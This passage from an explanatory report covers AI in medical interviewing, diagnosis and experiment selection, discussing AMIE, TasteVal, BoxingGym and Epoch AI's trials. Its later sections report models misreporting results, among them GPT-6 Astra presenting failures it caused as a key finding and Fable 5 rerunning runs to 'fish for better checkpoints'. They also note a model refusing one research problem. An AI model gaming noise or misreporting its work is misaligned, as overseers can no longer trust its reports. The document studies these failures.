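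AMIE ran on Google's general Gemini 2.5 models, with no extra medical training. Throughout the conversation, it updated a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, and used all three to choose its next question. Before giving its assessment, it read its summary back to the patient and invited corrections.

This structure seems to matter a great deal. As the first section described, an unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash asked no question in about 90% of its first replies to people's health concerns. AMIE used the same model for roughly half of the study, after the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro proved too slow. The two settings differ, but the comparison suggests that a model that rarely asks questions by default can still interview patients when its software and instructions require it.

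Eight doctors rated the conversations, with three assigned to each. They judged that AMIE had drawn out the main complaint very well in 97 of 98 cases. They were less satisfied with its questions about family history in four cases, past illnesses in two and medicines in one. In 43 cases, the raters found it acceptable that family history did not come up. These are strong results, but the raters couldn't tell from a transcript what a patient would have said to a question that AMIE never asked.

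The conversations also revealed that two further patients wanted to discuss something other than the reason for their visit recorded at booking. One concern was about pregnancy and the other about mental health, so the study's rules required both patients to leave. Other patients may have held something back, since fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential.

### What the supervision showed

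A doctor watched each chat live through a shared screen and could stop it if, for example, the patient became distressed or the conversation might cause harm. No doctor had to stop any of the 100 chats, but with a sample of that size, the true rate of chats that need stopping could plausibly be as high as about 3%.

Supervisors added to or corrected three conversations, according to Brodeur and colleagues' March preprint. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which suggests that AMIE's questions had not settled the matter. In another, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, AMIE had mistaken a past operation for a future one. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the *Lancet* version, reports up to six corrections or additions.

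The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint was mental health. Participants were English-speaking volunteers with a laptop or desktop computer. They were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients and knew that a doctor was watching. The results therefore provide little evidence about how AI questioning would work for frightened people using their phones at night.

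The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the interview improved anyone's health. Doctors had read the transcript in 44 surveyed visits. They found it helpful in 33 of these, and in 25 they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. In another 16 surveyed visits, the doctor had not had a chance to read it.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Three doctors established the final diagnosis from the patient's records eight weeks later. In 35 cases, the final diagnosis was based on the treating doctor's judgement, without a specialist or a test. That doctor might have seen AMIE's list, which could have made their diagnosis more likely to match it. But AMIE's accuracy was also high in the 46 cases that a test had confirmed, so this influence is unlikely to explain most of the result.

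Other systems already talk to real patients, with different kinds of oversight. Brodeur and colleagues mention Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health, where a doctor must rate every reply within 15 minutes. In *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, Palepu (2026) reports that AMIE can now hold video consultations, but presents them only in simulated settings.

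### More confident, whether right or wrong

AMIE's internal notes are a rare record of how an asker's beliefs change while questioning a real patient. After each reply, the system recorded a probability for every diagnosis on its list. Brodeur and colleagues compared the 55 conversations in which its first choice was right with the other 43.

As the conversation went on, AMIE's confidence rose in both groups, and the entropy of its list of diagnoses fell by a similar amount in each. But its diagnoses became more accurate only in the first group. In the second, the extra questions raised its confidence but left its accuracy about the same.

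Any rule that stops the questioning once the model is confident enough would therefore stop as readily when the model is wrong as when it is right. A fall in the model's own entropy is also poor evidence that it asked good questions. Some of the 43 patients may have needed an examination or a blood test that no question could replace, but a well-calibrated model would have stayed uncertain in those cases. Brodeur and colleagues cite earlier studies in which physicians' confidence was also unrelated to their accuracy.

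### Judging facts that someone else collected

The model in the emergency-department study that *Science* published in April 2026 never questioned a patient, although the study is sometimes taken as evidence that AI can handle patients. The model read the records of 76 patients at three points: on arrival, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is (triage); after a doctor's first evaluation; and on admission to the hospital or intensive care. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes the model's role as giving a second opinion.

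OpenAI's o1-preview was compared with two experienced doctors, and two other doctors judged the diagnoses without knowing who had made them (Fortune, 2026). At triage, the model's diagnosis was correct or nearly correct in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the first two doctors, a difference of 9 to 13 patients (epocrates). The gap was widest at this first stage, when the least information was available.

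So the model was good at judging incomplete facts, a skill that asking questions also requires. But it could suspect lupus in the case described earlier only because hospital staff had already recorded the patient's history of it.

The records were a harder test than many simulations in one respect, because nobody had tidied them up for the model. But they contained only text, while a doctor can also see that a patient is grey and sweating. Adam Rodman, an author of both this study and the AMIE study, told NPR that the model would probably have been less impressive with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

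Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* reports that Rodman sees triage as a promising use for such models. The clinic study doesn't directly support having AI question patients in triage, because AMIE never had to send a patient to emergency care.

### Too many tests

A system that suspects many diseases may recommend many tests. Peter Brodeur, a lead author of both Boston studies, warned in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model might find the right diagnosis but also "suggest unnecessary testing that could expose a patient to harm". He was not reporting a measured rate.

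In the AMIE study, AMIE wrote a plan of tests and treatment for each patient, which the researchers did not show to patients or doctors. Evaluators compared these plans with the doctors' plans without being told which was which. They gave the top score for cost-effectiveness to 86 of the doctors' 98 plans and 66 of AMIE's. The doctors' plans were also more practical, but the two sets were similar in safety.

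AMIE was at a disadvantage because, unlike the doctors, it could not examine the patient or read the medical records. The doctors often had its transcript as well. Having less information may justify a longer list of possible diagnoses and more tests. However, the comparison may hide some over-testing. To disguise who had written the plans, the researchers used software to rewrite each one with exactly two diagnostic steps, so a plan that listed many tests would have looked shorter than it was.

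Each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test wrongly comes back positive in 5% of healthy people, and the errors are independent, a healthy person who has ten tests has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Nobody acted on AMIE's plans, so the study doesn't show how often they would have caused false alarms.

There is less evidence on whether the AI asks too many questions. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed longer conversations, partly because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines. Of the 114 patients who started, 14 did not finish, but the researchers did not list tiredness or impatience among the reasons. The patients were volunteers paid $25 or $50, so people in ordinary care might be less patient.

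MAI-DxO, which ordered tests in the previous section's simulated cases, has not yet been evaluated for these risks in a reported trial with patients. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that a hospital study was planned. To assess over-testing, such a study would have to count the harm from tests as well as correct diagnoses.

### Who is responsible for a question nobody asked?

A missing question is harder to catch than a wrong statement. A doctor reading AMIE's transcript may notice a wrong operation date, but she has to think through how she would have conducted the interview herself to notice that AMIE never asked whether symptoms began suddenly. Doctors in the Boston study said that AMIE changed their task from gathering information to checking it, and some supervisors worried that doctors would fixate on the system's suggestions.

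There is a reasonable case for letting the system choose most of the questions. It has more time than a doctor, and Brodeur and colleagues cite research showing that physicians often miss key parts of a history and interrupt patients within seconds. But the clinician can examine the patient and knows which tests are practical. Clinicians could sensibly specify the danger signs the system must always ask about and let it adapt the rest of the interview to the patient. The doctor could then ask a few questions of her own before looking at the system's diagnoses.

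Under a 2024 policy from the organization that represents US state medical boards, "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" (quoted in Ashoo, 2026, *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*). Ashoo, himself a doctor, doubts that physicians can reliably catch AI's errors. The rule is especially hard to meet for omissions, since the doctor may never have seen the conversation, as in those 16 surveyed visits. It also offers little guidance when someone uses a chatbot at home and no doctor is involved.

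Developers and hospitals decide what the system must ask and when it may stop, and the doctor who receives the transcript can't change either. It would be fairer for developers and hospitals to share responsibility for those choices. They could also make the doctor's part easier by listing, at the top of each transcript, the danger signs the system did not ask about.

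## Can AI choose scientific experiments well?

AI can choose experiments well when someone has already defined the problem and each experiment quickly produces a clear score. Under those conditions, the best model tested was more efficient than human experts. Models are weaker at judging what a result means. In biology, where one answer can take weeks, the evidence is still mostly individual cases.

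Experiments gather information, as questions do, but a badly designed experiment still produces a number, and the experimenter has to notice that the number is worthless. A patient confused by a doctor's question, by contrast, can ask what it means. Measurements also vary from run to run. Averaging four of them halves the random error but doesn't reduce the error from a badly calibrated instrument, which is the same every time.

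When tests are slow, it can be better to run several at once, even if that means running more in total. The engineer with 1,000 versions of a program needs at most 10 tests if she runs them one after another. If each test took a week, she might prefer to run nine at once, spaced evenly through the list. That would leave about 100 versions, and two more rounds of nine would find the fault. She would run 27 tests instead of 10, but finish in three weeks instead of ten.

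The true explanation may also be missing from the list of hypotheses. A doctor who overlooks thyroid disease can find it in a textbook, but a scientist may be looking for something that nobody has described.

### Robot scientists

In 2004, Ross King and colleagues described a robot that chose its own experiments on yeast. It had to work out which gene was responsible for which step in a chemical pathway. It gave different nutrients to strains that each lacked one gene and recorded whether the strains grew.

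The robot picked the experiment with the lowest estimated cost of finishing the whole job. In simplified form, the estimate for an experiment $x$ with price $C_x$ is

$$C_x+\bar C\,\big(P(\text{growth})\,H_{\text{growth}}+P(\text{no growth})\,H_{\text{no growth}}\big)$$

where $\bar C$ is the average price of an experiment and each $H$ is the entropy that would remain after that result. Entropy in bits is roughly the number of yes/no experiments still to run, so the second part estimates the future bill.

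Suppose there are eight equally likely hypotheses and an average experiment costs $10. One experiment costs $20 and splits the hypotheses evenly, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty and gives an estimated total cost of $40. Another costs $5 and separates one hypothesis from the other seven, which leaves 2.46 bits on average and gives a total of about $30. The robot would run the cheaper experiment, although it provides only about half as much information.

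King and colleagues found that this rule cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The rule also did about as well as people. But the robot was rediscovering known biology, so the right answer was available to it.

Its successor, Adam, looked for the unidentified genes that encode certain yeast enzymes. In 2009, the team reported that Adam had proposed 20 hypotheses and had chosen and run laboratory experiments to test them. The results supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. The researchers then checked some of Adam's conclusions by hand and confirmed them. Every hypothesis had the same form, that a particular gene encodes a particular enzyme.

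A later robot, Eve, looked for drugs. It tested some of the compounds in a collection, predicted which of the others would work, and tested those next. In 2015, King's team reported that Eve had found that an anti-cancer compound blocks an enzyme in one of the malaria parasites.

### Experiments in simulated worlds

Language models can propose many more kinds of hypothesis than Adam could. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can also choose experiments that distinguish between hypotheses. The benchmark has ten simulated environments, each with a hidden mathematical model that generates the data. An agent runs up to ten experiments and then predicts new results.

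In one environment, a disease spreads through a population and the agent chooses when to count the infected. As an invented example, suppose that either 5% or 20% of the remaining healthy people catch it each day. A count on day 0 is useless because nobody is infected yet, and by day 100 almost everybody is infected at either rate. On day 10, about 40% of people would be infected at the lower rate and 89% at the higher one, so a single count could distinguish the two rates.

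The researchers wrote the hidden models, so they could calculate the expected information gain of any experiment. They compared the agent's choices with the best of 100 random experiments and called the shortfall *regret*. They also had the agent write a short explanation of its findings for a "novice", a copy of GPT-4o that had to make predictions without running any experiments.

The table shows the prediction errors when GPT-4o was the scientist. An error of zero means the predictions were as accurate as always predicting the average expected before seeing any data, and a negative error means they were more accurate.

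| Environment | Before experimenting | After ten experiments | Novice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of a disease | 0.54 | −1.06 | −1.08 |
| Falcon population | 1.95 | −0.57 | −0.65 |
| Predators and prey | 0.38 | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| Students' test answers | 0.12 | −0.24 | 0.12 |
| Growth of dugongs | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Survival after breast surgery | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Moral dilemmas | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
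| Strength of hidden signals | 0.30 | 0.59 | 4.75 |
| Smaller reward now or larger later | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Emotions after a gamble | 1.04 | 1.22 | 0.90 |

After ten experiments, GPT-4o did better than the simple average in only half of the environments. In four environments, its error was higher than before the first experiment, though each figure averages five runs and some of the differences could be due to chance. Gandhi and colleagues found that models sometimes read too much into a few observations, or made a strong assumption and kept it despite contrary data.

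Choosing experiments and using their results were partly separate skills here too. Of the six models tested, GPT-4o had the lowest regret. Qwen2.5-32B chose less informative experiments but still predicted well in some environments.

Software that fitted explicit statistical models to the data did not reliably help. On the falcon population, GPT-4o's error after ten experiments rose from −0.57 without the software to 0.04 with it. The same kind of help had greatly improved weak models' performance at Battleship, where the rules supplied a correct model of the board. In BoxingGym, the language model had to write the statistical model itself, and it tended to choose one that was too simple, such as a straight line for a curved relationship.

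A language model helps simulate the people in the emotion and moral-dilemma environments. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which presents a newer method for designing experiments, excludes both on the grounds that they reveal a language model's preferences rather than a mechanism to discover.

Tianshi Zheng and colleagues published NewtonBench in October 2025. Its 324 tasks use altered laws of physics, so a model that gives the textbook formula will be wrong. The strongest models could discover some of these laws by experimenting, but did much worse when the system was complex or the measurements were noisy. Giving stronger models a tool for running code sometimes made them worse, because they stopped exploring too soon and settled for a formula that fitted only fairly well.

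### Experiments on AI systems

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested newer models on eight open-ended AI research problems. The problems are secret so that future models can't train on the solutions, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they did not use in the test. In the published problem, the task is to choose 500 million tokens (pieces of words) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The selection is judged by how well a small model trained on it predicts good text in all nine languages, which count equally. The collection has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving Zulu an equal share would mean using every Zulu page more than four times. A researcher might run an experiment to test whether that much repetition helps.

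Jaffe and Sherburn separated the choice of experiments from programming skill by having the model under test only describe each experiment. A fixed coding agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single processor and reported the results. Each attempt allowed 40 hours of processor time within 120 hours overall. The model received a score for each submission, but a hidden dataset determined its final score.

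The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. The experts had 4 to 16 paid hours to read about the field beforehand, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard.

Efficiency is the ratio of processor time that the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

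$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{expert's hours}}{\text{model's hours}}$$

The comparison uses the worse of the two final scores. If the model matches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes behind and the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of these ratios, so a model that is four times as efficient on one problem and half as efficient on another gets $\sqrt{4\times 0.5}$, or about 1.4.

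Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone barely changed the result. Claude Fable 5.1's multiplier was about 1.7 on the seven problems it attempted, but the interval included no advantage over the experts. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary.

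The comparison favored the humans in one respect, since it set a model's average over six attempts against the best human attempt. But the multiplier can exaggerate a gap because it always counts the full 40 hours for the weaker side, even if that side stopped making progress earlier. If an expert reached a final score at hour 25 and the model matched it at hour 20, the multiplier would be 2 rather than 1.25. This rule is defensible, because 15 hours of fruitless experiments are also a sign of poor choices.

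The figure for Opus 5.5 is also partly indirect. A direct comparison ignores anything a model achieves beyond the experts' best score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and convert the result using Opus 5.0's multiplier.

A model can save a lot of time without achieving a much better final result. Suppose an expert's score rises only from 0.9 to 1.0 between hours 20 and 40. A model that reaches 1.0 at hour 20 has a multiplier of 2, but might finish at 1.1. This may help explain why the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 15 months.

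Some of the improvement may come from better predictions, since an agent that can foresee a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows.

### Do Epoch AI's findings conflict with this?

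The research group Epoch AI reached a much less favourable conclusion when it tried six models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that an earlier round covered six models and 11 tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set other models' output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

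TasteVal and Epoch's tasks mostly measure different skills. In TasteVal, the problem is fixed and a score shows whether each submission improved on the last. Each attempt also continues until the time runs out, so a model can't stop at its first solution. Under these conditions, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts were still improving after hour 30, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. An agent writing a research article has to decide for itself when its work is good enough to stop, without a reliable score to guide it.

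Another experiment by Jaffe and Sherburn supports this explanation. They hid the scoring method on four problems, so models had to devise their own measures of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores.

Both sets of results also show a weakness in how AI checks its findings. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also combined several training runs in one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

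This weakness matters more when progress is hard to find. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a new training method. The target was the improvement human researchers achieved in a paper neither model had seen. Sol's best method reached 15% of that improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method did not help.

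Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which let random variation make their methods look better. An agent that runs a useless method ten times and reports only the best result will show an average "improvement" of about 1.5 standard deviations. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", so it evidently recognised the problem. The test covers only one human discovery, but it shows that an agent can understand how noise affects results and still use it to mislead.

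Neither models nor people produced a radically new idea in TasteVal. A language model classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found no invented components. The human submissions had no invented components either, and 72% of them combined existing techniques. TasteVal therefore can't show whether experts are more inventive than models.

It also leaves out the choice of which problem to study. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to judge 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. However, the researchers were judging proposals, and the ones they preferred might not have produced the best results.

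### Searching for surprises

An agent with a large set of data and no fixed question needs some way to decide which findings deserve attention. AutoDiscovery, a system from the research institute Ai2, ranks them by *Bayesian surprise*, or how far the evidence changes what the model believed. The usual measure for a result $y$ is

$$S(y)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid y)\,\log_2\frac{P(\theta\mid y)}{P(\theta)}$$

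Surprise depends on the result that occurred. The average surprise over all possible results equals the expected information gain. An agent can therefore use expected information gain to choose an experiment and surprise to rank the results afterwards.

Suppose a chemist gives a new catalyst a 5% chance of working and has a perfect test. Success would bring 4.3 bits of surprise and failure only 0.07, so the expected information gain is 0.29 bits. Testing a second catalyst with a 50% chance of working would bring 1 bit whatever the result. An agent that maximises expected information would test the second catalyst, while one that seeks the largest possible surprise would test the first. Testing long shots makes sense when each test takes little time or money, as when software searches existing data, but it can quickly use up a laboratory's budget.

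Surprising results are also more likely to be mistakes. If the chemist tests 100 such long shots and the test is wrong one time in ten, the test will identify about 4.5 working catalysts and wrongly pick about 9.5 useless ones. Allowing for those errors reduces the surprise of a positive result from 4.3 bits to about 0.5. An agent that trusts its data too much will rank false discoveries highest.

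Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes how students at the University of Washington tried AutoDiscovery in spring 2026. One group found signs that routine tests of lithium batteries might make the batteries age faster. The evidence was only a correlation, so confirming the effect would take a controlled experiment. Another group, using simulated data from 24,000 nuclear-reactor designs, found about half of the system's hypotheses illogical and none worth pursuing. When given real reactor measurements, the system produced about 15 possible leads.

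Another group was inserting light-sensitive segments into proteins. AutoDiscovery suggested that successful insertions were attached at a few strong points rather than many weak ones, and this held for every design the group had tested in the laboratory. But the pattern matched a long-established principle of protein binding. A result can surprise a language model without being new to scientists, so surprise is more useful for finding leads than for measuring discovery. The system also had not chosen the next experiment, because the laboratory results already existed.

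### Why biology is harder

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, note that laboratories have confirmed several findings from AI systems, but describe the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". In mathematics and programming, software can check a solution almost instantly and at negligible cost, so an agent can try a huge number of them. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and usually resolves only part of the question.

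If each round of an experiment takes six weeks and gives one yes/no answer, an agent can complete eight rounds in a year. Eight perfect answers could distinguish 256 hypotheses, but if one answer in ten is wrong, they provide at most 4.2 bits, enough to distinguish about 19. Real laboratories can run many tests in parallel and measure more than yes or no, but an agent can't use the result of one test to choose another in the same round.

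Slow feedback also makes it hard to train an AI to experiment better, because reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts. Scoring a submission in TasteVal typically takes less than ten minutes, but a single attempt in biology might take months. A failure could mean that the hypothesis was wrong, the cells were contaminated or the experiment was too small to detect the effect.

Adam avoided much of this difficulty because yeast grows quickly, a robot can run many cultures at once, and growth is easy to measure. Testing a treatment for a chronic disease has none of these advantages, and a poorly chosen experiment can harm patients.

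Fang and colleagues envision scientists choosing which experiments to pursue while AI reviews the hypotheses as results arrive and records which hypothesis led to each result. If that record included every failed and repeated run, an agent would find it much harder to pass off a lucky result as a discovery.
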